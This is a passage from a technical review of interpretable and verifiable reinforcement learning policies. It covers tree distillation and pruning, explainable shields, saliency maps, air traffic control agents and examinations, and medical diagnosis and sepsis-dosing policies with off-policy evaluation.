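A decision tree that is easy to verify is of little use if it performs badly. Kohler and colleagues distilled neural policies into about 40,000 smaller ones, including linear formulas, trees and very small networks. The small policies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games.

No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on a lunar landing task, and a tree did on *Pong*. None of the small policies reached the target score on *Seaquest*, an Atari game with 180 inputs, compared with 20 for *Pong*. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

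In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. The table compares some of their trees with the networks used to train them.

| Task | Inputs | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
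| Walking robot | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better than the network on the lunar lander, perhaps because the network had learned details that did not generalise. On the last two tasks, the tree lost about half the reward. A larger tree might have kept more of it, but would have been harder to read.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes, and restores them if the reward falls too far. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous controls, this method cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 237 to 206, a modest loss given how much the reward varied between runs.

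This way of pruning is risky for a safety-critical policy because a leaf that handles a rare emergency gets few visits, and removing it may hardly change the average reward. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their test for restoring them depends on the reward. They did not verify any of the pruned trees, and a developer who prunes a tree for use in aircraft or medicine would have to verify it afterwards.

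In some environments, a simple policy can perform as well as any other. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of using interpretable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. The proof is about mazes, so it does not show that a small tree can treat sepsis well.

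### Rules, programs and what counts as readable

Some researchers use other readable forms. Bastani and colleagues mention an early method that searches for policies in the form of short programs, but neural networks outperformed it even on cart-pole. Kohler and colleagues print a simpler program for Mountain Car, which computes three scores from the car's position x and speed v:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
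- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the program pushes right if the car is moving right at a speed of 0.01 and left if it is moving left at that speed. These two short calculations reveal a sensible strategy of pushing in the direction of travel to build up speed, but they do not prove that the car reaches the top from every starting point.

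*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules that combine both ideas. Each condition compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, and each rule gives the action as a linear formula. These slanted boundaries, called oblique, can replace many of the splits in an ordinary tree. Two rules were enough to match the neural policy on Mountain Car.

Across nine control tasks, the rules performed at least about as well as those from competing methods and were usually shorter. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models, not people, judge how understandable the rules were. The researchers did not prove any properties of the policies and left verification to future work. Oblique boundaries also turn the boxes into many-sided shapes, so a verifier has to solve a small linear program instead of comparing ranges.

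Whether a policy is readable depends on what the reader wants to do. Kohler and colleagues distinguish working out a single action from reading the whole policy. They estimate the effort of the first from the time a computer takes to run the policy step by step, and the effort of the second from the program's length.

A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons to find an action, but reading the whole tree means reading 1,023 questions. A network with 8 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 4 outputs has only about 450 weights, but it uses all of them to find one action. The tree is therefore easier to follow for one patient. The network is shorter to write down, though few people would learn much by reading its weights. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly calls deep VIPER trees explainable, because someone can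 always list the rules behind an action, but not interpretable, because people could not carry out the calculations themselves.

Kohler and colleagues also found that verification time rose exponentially with the size of their small networks. Among those networks, simpler policies were therefore easier to verify. They did not time the verification of trees, so this result does not show which type of policy is easiest to verify.

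### What reading a policy can reveal

Reading a policy can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found such a fault in *Pong*, where each player has to return the ball past the other's paddle. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so a policy can place its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Neural policies scored well this way, but they failed even to catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent.

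They discovered this with a policy that works in readable stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, the second computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree then chooses the action. Once they saw that the policy relied on the opponent's paddle, they removed the distance between the paddles from the available relations and retrained it, which corrected the fault. In nine Atari games, their readable policies scored about as well as ordinary neural policies, or better.

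A treatment policy could take a similar shortcut. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they suspect a patient is deteriorating. A policy trained on their records may learn to raise the dose whenever the test has been ordered, regardless of its result. This rule would work on the recorded patients but fail in a hospital that orders the test for everyone. A doctor who saw "test ordered" as a question in a decision tree would probably object at once.

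A verifier checks only the properties it is given, so it would not have revealed this problem by itself. It could prove that the dose never exceeds the maximum even if the policy relied on the shortcut. But once somebody suspects the shortcut, a verifier can check whether ordering the test ever changes the dose when all other inputs stay the same. Reading a policy can therefore help people decide which properties to verify.

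An interpretable policy needs inputs that people understand. A question such as "is pixel 3,412 brighter than 0.4?" is easy to read but means little. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their decision tree for *Pong* seven numbers instead of the image, and Delfosse and colleagues assumed that another program had already identified the objects. In a hospital, laboratory values need no such program, but scans and written notes do, and the program is often a neural network itself. If it misses a tumour, a proof about the tree does not protect against that error, because the tree receives the wrong input.

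### Can a saliency map replace a readable policy?

A saliency map does not require a simpler policy or readable inputs, which makes it attractive for images. One way to produce one is to blur each part of the image in turn and measure how much the action's score changes. The parts that change the score most appear brightest.

Maps of this general kind made the *Pong* policies appear to act for sensible reasons, so they did not reveal that the policies would fail without a visible opponent. Delfosse and colleagues point out that such a map shows that something is important but not why. If a map highlights the ball and both paddles, a viewer may assume that the policy is following the ball when it is following the opponent.

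A better test is to change only one thing in the scene, for example by making the opponent invisible, and see whether the policy responds as the explanation predicts. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) applies this kind of counterfactual analysis to saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning and supports using the maps to suggest hypotheses, not to settle them.

Even an accurate map describes only one decision, so it can help an engineer choose a property to verify but cannot support a guarantee.

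### Does a proof about the tree cover the network?

If a developer extracted a tree from a network, proved the tree safe, and then deployed the network because it performs better, the proof would not apply to the network. A fault in the tree may also be absent from the network, as with the faulty toy *Pong* tree, whose counterexample did not occur in the original network. Bastani and colleagues could not rule out that the network had different faults.

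A proof about the tree does not transfer to the network just because the two usually agree, since even rare differences become likely over a long run. Once they choose different actions, the network may enter states that the tree never reaches. To transfer the proof, an engineer would have to show that the network always chooses an action the proof permits, which means verifying the network itself.

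The simplest solution is to deploy the tree. If that would reduce performance too much, the verified tree could serve as the backup in a Simplex design. A tree used only to explain the network can still help people find faults, but a proof about the tree does not by itself verify the network.

A policy does not have to be interpretable to be verified. Verifiers have proved or disproved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and Mandal and colleagues certified neural policies for docking a spacecraft, although nobody can read a rule from the weights of either. If the requirement is precise and the verifier finishes, understanding the network does not make the proof stronger. It helps with questions the proof doesn't answer, such as whether the requirement was the right one and whether the policy has learned something that nobody thought to forbid.

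### Explaining the shield instead

Developers can also keep the neural policy and make only its safety limits readable. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for shields, which are often large tables listing the permitted actions in every state. Their method first computes the risk of each action from a model of the environment. It then builds a tree that sorts states into four groups:

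- **Safe:** every action has an acceptably low risk.
- **Critical:** only some actions do.
- **Dangerous:** no action does, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Unsafe:** the policy has already broken the requirement.

For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If a user asks why the shield blocked an action, the method shows the most likely sequences of events leading from that action to a violation, even if the policy acted as safely as possible afterwards.

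In the largest motorway driving task, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, whereas the new method's first tree had 57 and its second trees averaged 45. Another task required a taxiing aircraft to stay within 0.8 metres of the centreline and 20 degrees of the correct heading. In one version, the method turned a shield with 1,105 entries into a first tree of 21 nodes and second trees of about 6.

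The first tree reproduces the shield's classification of every state exactly, whereas a VIPER tree only approximates its network. An auditor can therefore check the shield against the written requirements by reading the tree. The safety guarantee still comes from the shield.

The neural policy remains a black box, so a controller could learn why the shield refused a turn but not why the policy chose one permitted turn over another. Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them.

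## What has been shown in air traffic control?

Air traffic control has a safety rule precise enough for a verifier to check. In the UK's basic training course, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that instructors also expect each instruction, or clearance, to keep the aircraft apart even if the controller never gives another.

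Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet and another, at 28,000 feet, wants to climb to 34,000. They are 20 nautical miles apart and closing at 8 miles a minute. If the second aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it reaches 31,000 feet after 90 seconds, when the two are still 8 miles apart, so a clearance straight to 34,000 looks safe. But if it climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be 125 feet below the other aircraft when they are 5 miles apart. A careful controller clears it to 29,000 feet first, then to 34,000 once the aircraft have passed. If the radio fails in the meantime, they still pass 1,000 feet apart.

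This fail-safe standard is stricter than the minimum distances, but it makes verification easier in one respect, because a verifier can check a clearance without predicting the policy's later decisions. It only has to show that the aircraft stay apart if they carry on as instructed. Carrying on as instructed then plays the role of the backup controller in a Simplex design. The verifier would still have to allow for a range of climb rates, winds and pilot delays, and for aircraft arriving from neighbouring sectors.

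### Learning to separate aircraft

Brittain and Wei's 2019 paper on an autonomous air traffic controller was one of the first in a recent series of attempts to apply deep RL to air traffic control. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2019 paper simplified the task. All the aircraft flew at the same height along fixed routes, and the policy could only speed them up, slow them down or hold their speed to keep them 3 nautical miles apart.

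Later researchers added turns, but most left out climbs and descents. A 2022 system by Vouros and colleagues includes turns, climbs, speed changes and several aircraft, but its safety penalty applies only when aircraft lose separation. Such training does not discourage the direct climb to 34,000 feet if the simulated aircraft climbs fast enough to keep its separation.

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues worked on a different mismatch, between RL policies, which usually steer in many small steps, and controllers, who use the radio sparingly. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm, to train a policy that guides two aircraft at the same height through an invented sector. Every six seconds, the policy can turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, so it has five possible actions. The reward includes a penalty for giving an instruction soon after the last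 one, which fades over a minute. As a result, the policy learns to give instructions in bursts.

The method, action stacking, combines each burst of turn instructions into a single clearance. The software runs the policy repeatedly on the same radar picture, updating only the instructed heading, until the policy no longer outputs the same turn. Seven right turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees". When the aircraft only had to follow their routes, stacking cut the average number of instructions from 14.5 to 7.2 per half-hour run. A policy with 37 actions, which could order turns of up to 90 degrees directly, averaged 6.3.

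When the two aircraft also had to avoid each other, the stacked policy lost separation in one of 100 runs. The 37-action policy lost it in nine, so the smaller action set seems to have made training more effective. But one loss in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. Even the observed rate is one loss for every 50 hours of controlling two aircraft in an otherwise empty sector. The stacked policy also gave an average of 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds, which is a lot of radio traffic for two aircraft.

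The policy's network has ten inputs and 128 hidden units, fewer units than a single ACAS Xu network, so current verifiers could probably prove or disprove many properties of one evaluation. However, a 70-degree turn results from eight evaluations, seven that select a turn and one that ends the burst, so a proof about the clearance would have to cover all eight. The paper reports tests of the policy but no proofs.

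### One aircraft in heavy traffic

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy that controls a single aircraft. At each decision, the policy chooses from 27 actions, which combine three options each for heading, speed and height. It is a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, and it turns random numbers into a score for each action by removing noise in ten steps. This design is meant to keep several good manoeuvres available, so that a climb still scores well when other traffic blocks a left turn.

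The diffusion policy was tested on 1,000 flights at each of three traffic levels. A loss of separation meant coming within 10 kilometres (5.4 nautical miles) of another aircraft at the same altitude, and a near mid-air collision meant coming within 200 metres. The table gives the share of flights with each event under the diffusion policy and a policy trained with PPO.

| Other aircraft | Diffusion: loss of separation | Diffusion: near-collision | PPO: loss of separation | PPO: near-collision |
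|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 36 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| 48 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% | 6.4% |

The diffusion policy is clearly better than the PPO policy, but it still had 12 near-collisions in 1,000 flights in the heaviest traffic. The task was also made easier because the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. It is closer to steering one aircraft through traffic than to directing all the aircraft, as a controller does.

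The reward also matches the safety rule poorly. Arriving earns 1 point, a loss of separation subtracts 0.5, and each step subtracts 0.001. Running out of time after 1,000 steps typically subtracts another 0.5. A flight that loses separation once and then arrives therefore scores higher than one that stays clear of all traffic but runs out of time, whereas a real controller would prefer the second.

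Even converting these results into a rate per flight hour is hard. In the heaviest traffic, successful flights averaged 302 steps of about 30 seconds each, or two and a half hours, in a square that the other aircraft cross in half an hour. Either the policy makes very long detours or the stated step length is wrong.

### Project Bluebird's copy of London's airspace

Project Bluebird has tried to remove many of these simplifications. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading provider of air traffic services. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's main tool, a detailed simulator of the high-level airspace that controllers at the London Area Control Centre manage.

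The digital twin uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also use live traffic data. A researcher picks one or more of its 32 sectors for software or a person to control, and traffic in the others follows the recorded or live data. Clearances include headings, direct routes, climbs, descents, speeds and handovers to the next sector. Simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand an instruction. The software receives only a wind forecast, and the wind that moves the aircraft can differ from it.

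Two aircraft of the same type rarely descend in the same way, so the twin adds variation learned from past flights to a standard physical model. Pepper and colleagues checked its most likely predictions against a week of real Boeing 737-800 descents in July 2019. The predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. Even an error of 566 feet per minute would use up the 1,000 feet of vertical separation in less than two minutes, which is a good reason for controllers to give clearances that don't rely on exact predictions.

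The twin can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so a policy could train on a year of traffic in roughly a week. But it represents the busier airspace nearer London's airports only in simplified form, and researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues are building an assurance case for the twin (*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, 2026). The case is a structured argument that ties each claim about the twin's accuracy to evidence. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use, and any guarantee about a policy in the twin would be subject to the same reservation. The project also plans a live shadow trial, in which software would work on current traffic without directing it.

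### An examination for software

New NATS trainees spend five months on a basic course, in which they control traffic in about 30 practice exercises set in an invented sector called Medway. The UK's aviation regulator sets the requirements for the course. Working with controllers and instructors, the Bluebird team adapted the course for software and called it Machine Basic Training. Developers can use the practice exercises freely but cannot see the examination exercises.

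In the examination, the software controls three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. For each run, the instructor grades four competencies (safety, controlling, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors) on a four-point scale and gives reasons in a written report. The examination does not cover radio communication or human factors, which trainees also have to master. A certified assessor reads the reports and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can overlook a small isolated error but fail a candidate for a repeated fault in technique.

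Such judgements mean little if instructors disagree. In their paper on the examination, Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to independently mark each of 19 runs, some controlled by human trainees and the rest by software. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), was 0.64, far above the values from randomly shuffled scores. The instructors agreed as well about software as about trainees. However, a value of 0.64 still allows one instructor to be noticeably harsher than another, which makes the separate assessor important.

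Two programs, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to plan each aircraft's route and heights, repeatedly adjusting the plans to make them safer and more efficient. Neither program uses reinforcement learning. Hawk took the examination again in August, after its developers revised its rules.

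| Program and date | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon and Hawk both failed on safety because they gave clearances that did not ensure separation, even though Falcon never lost separation and the assessor's comments record that Hawk maintained it throughout. The comments on Hawk list six such failures and one clearance that was outright unsafe. Most RL papers measure safety by counting losses of separation, and both programs would have had a perfect score on that measure.

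Hawk's improvement shows the practical value of rules that people can read. In January, the assessor criticised its plans as short-term and not fully developed. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August its planning was satisfactory, although Hawk was still not safe enough to pass. The developer of a neural policy would have to turn the same criticism into a reward or new training examples and then retrain the network, which could make other behaviour worse.

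Hawk failed the most important competency in a beginners' course. This supports a more cautious view than that of Pepper and colleagues, who consider Hawk close to a passing grade and believe current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios.

They also list RL among the methods behind the project's five mature agents. However, the two published rounds covered only rule-based and optimisation-based programs, so they do not show how an RL policy would perform.

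### What would a pass establish?

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, but only for a property that somebody has written down. In the examination, an instructor judges three cases and can object to anything that happens in them, including faults nobody thought to specify. This is useful in air traffic control, where much of good practice is hard to express as a formula. Pepper and colleagues go further, arguing that formal methods and automatically generated scenarios cannot replace the judgement of trained controllers.

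Three half-hour runs are very weak statistical evidence, though. By the 3/n rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation would only show that the rate is below two an hour. That bound also assumes the runs resemble ordinary traffic, but training specialists designed the exercises to pose particular problems.

Three good runs are also weaker evidence about a neural network than about a trainee, because a network's skill may not carry over to similar conflicts. Trainees who pass still need more advanced training before they can qualify. A pass would therefore be a reason to keep testing a policy, but not to let it control aircraft.

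A failure is more informative, because the report lists which clearances were wrong and why. Engineers could use these reports to decide what to verify. If an instructor objects that a clearance relied on a fast climb, an engineer can turn the objection into the property that, for every climb rate in a stated range, the aircraft stay separated without further instructions. A verifier can then look for every situation in which the policy violates this property, not just the one the instructor saw.

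Repeated use could weaken the examination. If developers read detailed reports on the hidden exercises and their software is tested on them again, a better grade may partly reflect preparation for those exercises. NATS also treats the exercises as proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the test. The team plans to release an equivalent open set, which would help with both problems as long as some exercises remained hidden.

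### Would controllers take the advice?

A learned policy would probably start as an adviser, so its value would depend on whether controllers used its advice sensibly. The European research project MAHALO studied this in simulations with controllers, varying how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts and how much the display showed about the reasons for the advice.

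Controllers' acceptance of advice is weak evidence that the advice is safe. A controller who prefers to turn the faster aircraft may readily accept advice to do so, even when it is wrong. A display that makes the advice look well reasoned could also lead controllers to accept bad advice. An experiment on acceptance should therefore include some bad advice and measure how often controllers reject it.

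In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) tried using saliency maps to explain a policy that steers one aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the policy turns the aircraft 5 degrees left, turns it 5 degrees right or keeps its heading. The map shows how much a small change in each input would change the score of the best action.

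In the map for one sample flight, the coordinates of the no-fly zone mattered most while the aircraft was passing the zone, and the target mattered most afterwards. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the policy's priority shifts from safety to reaching the target.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. The no-fly zone is always in the same place, so the network cannot learn from training what the zone's two coordinates mean. It may have learned only to fly a curve around the middle of the square. A high value on the map shows that the score would change if the coordinates did, but not that the aircraft would avoid a zone somewhere else. Moving the zone would show whether the aircraft still avoids it.

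The map is also based on the score of the best action, not the gap between that score and the others, so an input that raises all three scores equally would look important without affecting the turn. Mehmeti and colleagues present the work as preliminary and report no trial with controllers. Their plans include counterfactual explanations, which would be more useful because they describe what the policy would do if something were different.

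### SMART, a planning tool already in service

In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI tool that helps traffic managers decide how to route and schedule flights so that no part of the airspace becomes too crowded. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the head of Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, said that it does not automate air traffic control and that controllers still separate the aircraft.

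According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing. FAA specialists review its output and send recommendations to a national command centre. The centre passes these to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis (2026) describes the technology as predictive machine learning, not generative AI, but this does not establish that it is a reinforcement learning policy.

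With so many people between the software and the aircraft, a bad forecast is more likely to cause delays or an overloaded sector than a collision. An overloaded sector still affects safety because controllers have less time for each aircraft. It would be useful to verify that SMART never recommends sending a sector more flights than it can handle.

The FAA began using SMART in the airspace around three airports near Washington on 21 September and announced an expansion to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November. It credited SMART with rerouting 180 flights between those dates, fewer than four a day, and saving an average of 10 minutes on each, but these figures do not measure safety.

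On 9 October, well before the expansion, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the initial rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If that evaluation began at launch, the expansion came about 40 days before it was due to end. AVweb notes that the FAA's announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, although Davis reports that officials described phased testing and staff training before the expansion.

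House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes their concern that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a problem of generative AI, so the word may not fit SMART's errors, but a predictive model can still make wrong predictions with high confidence. A former controller interviewed by KUNR was less critical, calling SMART a step in the right direction but saying the FAA was overstating its benefits.

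On 13 November, three days after the FAA announced the expansion, a telecommunications outage forced it to halt departures nationwide. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that officials looked into a possible connection with SMART. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the fault appeared to involve a network carrying radio communications between pilots and controllers. Ortutay and Funk report that by 16 November, government officials and Air Space Intelligence had denied that SMART was responsible, and nobody had shown a link.

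## What has been shown in diagnosis and treatment?

Developers can test an air traffic policy in a simulator that follows the physics of flight, but there is no equally reliable simulator of a patient. This matters more for treatment than for diagnosis. Measuring a patient's haemoglobin does not change it, so if a record contains every result a diagnostic policy might ask for, developers can replay the case and see what the policy would have concluded. They cannot test a treatment policy this way, because a drug changes the patient and the record does not show what a different dose would have done.

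### Choosing the next test

At each step, a diagnostic policy either orders another test or stops and names a disease. Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, trained neural networks to do this for anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, and lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The state lists each test's result, or −1 if the network has not yet ordered that test. A correct diagnosis earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1. Repeating a test also loses 1 and ends the case. In the lupus task, each new test also carries a penalty, which is largest for a kidney biopsy.

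Muyama and colleagues used artificial patients. For anaemia, they generated 70,000 cases and labelled them with a decision tree based on published guidance. For lupus, they used a published points system that requires at least 10 points for a diagnosis.

The best anaemia networks were right in 96.6 per cent of cases on average and took 4.6 actions per case, which were the diagnosis and between three and four tests. The most accurate lupus networks were right in 98.8 per cent of cases but took 22 actions. Lupus networks chosen to balance accuracy against the amount of testing were right in 96.4 per cent of cases and took fewer than ten actions.

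Some of the errors would hardly matter to a doctor. In one run, the men whom the network wrongly classified as free of anaemia had an average haemoglobin of 12.98 grams per decilitre, just under the threshold of 13. A verifier would report a violation, although doctors rarely diagnose anaemia so close to the threshold.

The lupus errors were more serious. One network's most common false alarm was to diagnose lupus after two positive antibody tests, which together are worth fewer than 10 points. The same network missed 130 cases of lupus, mainly because it stopped testing too early.

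The rule "never diagnose lupus while the results so far are worth fewer than 10 points" is a precise property of a single decision, because those results are the network's inputs. Muyama and colleagues relied on testing the network, but a verifier could search for every violation of the rule, and a shield could refuse the diagnosis and order another medical test.

The sequence of tests, which they describe as self-explanatory, shows a doctor that the network checked one patient's haemoglobin, then the size of the red cells, then iron stores. Unlike a decision tree, it doesn't show whether a slightly different result would have changed the diagnosis.

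### From artificial patients to real ones

In *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data*, Muyama, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the anaemia experiment with records of 1,127 patients at a Paris hospital. They trained networks on new artificial cases, adjusted them on most of the real records and tested them on the records of 114 patients.

| Method | Correct diagnoses | Average actions per patient |
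|---|---|---|
| Decision tree written with an expert | 57% | 3.2 |
| Best reinforcement learning network | 77% | 3.2 |
| Decision tree trained on the real records | 82% | 10.7 |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 87% | Uses all 11 results at once |

The network needed far fewer tests than the trained tree and had the best score on a measure that gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight. But with only 114 patients, its accuracy of 77 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

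The result for the expert's tree matters most for verification. The tree was right about every artificial patient, because Muyama and colleagues had used it to label them, but it was wrong about 43 per cent of the real ones. Even if a verifier had correctly proved that a network always agreed with the tree, the network would have misdiagnosed those same patients.

### Language models that order tests

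Real records have gaps because doctors order only some of the possible tests. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fills these gaps with DiagGym, a language model trained on hospital records. DiagGym receives the patient's history, earlier results and true diagnosis, then generates a plausible result for the next test ordered. The researchers used this simulator to train a second language model, DiagAgent, by reinforcement learning. DiagAgent does not see the diagnosis, and its reward favours correct diagnoses, relevant tests and short investigations.

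Qiu and colleagues evaluated DiagAgent in two ways. When it received the tests that doctors had actually ordered and only had to name the disease, its largest version was right in 87.9 per cent of cases from the hospital database used in its training. When it had to choose the tests itself, with DiagGym supplying the results, accuracy fell to 62.6 per cent, still more than 10 percentage points above the next best system. DiagAgent averaged 6.7 turns per case, while the general-purpose model DeepSeek-v3 stopped after about 2.5.

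DiagAgent's lead was smaller on cases from other sources, where it scored 63.8 per cent against 60.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. DiagAgent also had the advantage of being trained in the simulator used for the test.

Three doctors reviewed 100 simulated cases, and a majority judged 95 of them medically coherent. That is a good result for a simulator, but a coherent case may not match what would have happened to the real patient. DiagGym also uses the diagnosis to generate each result, so textbook findings may be more common in its cases than in real patients. A policy trained on these cases could do badly with unusual ones.

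Qiu and colleagues tested DiagAgent but did not formally verify it, and current verifiers could hardly do so. Its largest version has about 14 billion weights, while even the best tool in the 2025 verification competition failed to resolve many questions about image transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. For a proof, engineers would also have to define the set of texts that describe, for example, a patient with chest pain. A more practical option is to check the model's output with ordinary software, which could block a final diagnosis until certain medical tests are complete.

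### The AI Clinician

The best-known treatment policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis patients in intensive care. Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, formulated the problem as an MDP:

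- **States.** They divided each patient's record into four-hour periods, described each period with 48 variables and grouped similar periods into 750 states. Death and discharge are two further states.
- **Actions.** Each drug has five dose levels, including none, which gives 25 combinations.
- **Rewards.** Survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, with a discount factor of 0.99.
- **Transitions.** They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

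They then solved the MDP by dynamic programming. The policy is a table with 750 entries, not a neural network, though other researchers have since trained deep networks for the same task.

The training data came from 13,666 admissions to one Boston hospital, and the final test used another 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. Imperial College's news item, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, says that the system learnt from about 100,000 patients, which seems to include the test patients.

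The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors in 30 per cent of periods, while the doctors gave them in 17 per cent. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of its policy at 84.5 points and the doctors' at 56.9. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

Those figures imply a very large benefit. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, a value of 84.5 means a mortality of at most about 8 per cent, whereas 16.4 per cent of the test patients died in hospital. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality. An error in the estimate is more likely than a halving of mortality through better dosing alone.

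### Estimating a policy that nobody has followed

No patient in these records was treated by the AI Clinician, so its value had to come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of other people's decisions. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. A patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

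(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) ÷ (probability that the doctors take it).

The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' returns.

Few patients receive treatment that matches the recommendations throughout. Suppose doctors take the recommended action 30 per cent of the time, independently at each of ten decisions. All ten would match in 0.3¹⁰ of cases, or about 0.12 patients in 20,000. If any mismatch reduced a patient's weight to zero, probably no patients would count towards the estimate.

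Thirty per cent is not too pessimistic. In the test data, vasopressor doses were close to the recommendation 58 per cent of the time and fluid doses 36 per cent. If the two were independent, both would match about 21 per cent of the time. The average patient in the Boston data also had about 14 decisions rather than ten.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a slightly different policy, which takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the rest of the time. In the example, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.3 = 3.3. A mismatch on an action that doctors choose 10 per cent of the time multiplies it by only about 0.004. A patient with one such mismatch in place of a match therefore counts about 800 times less, and the few patients with the most matches still dominate the estimate.

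In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by applying the method to a policy that never gives either drug. In most of their runs, it scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that only patients who needed no drugs match such a policy, and these are the healthiest. They argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

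That reply shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-treatment policy, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were typical. It also concedes that the evaluation method can give a high score to a policy no doctor would use.

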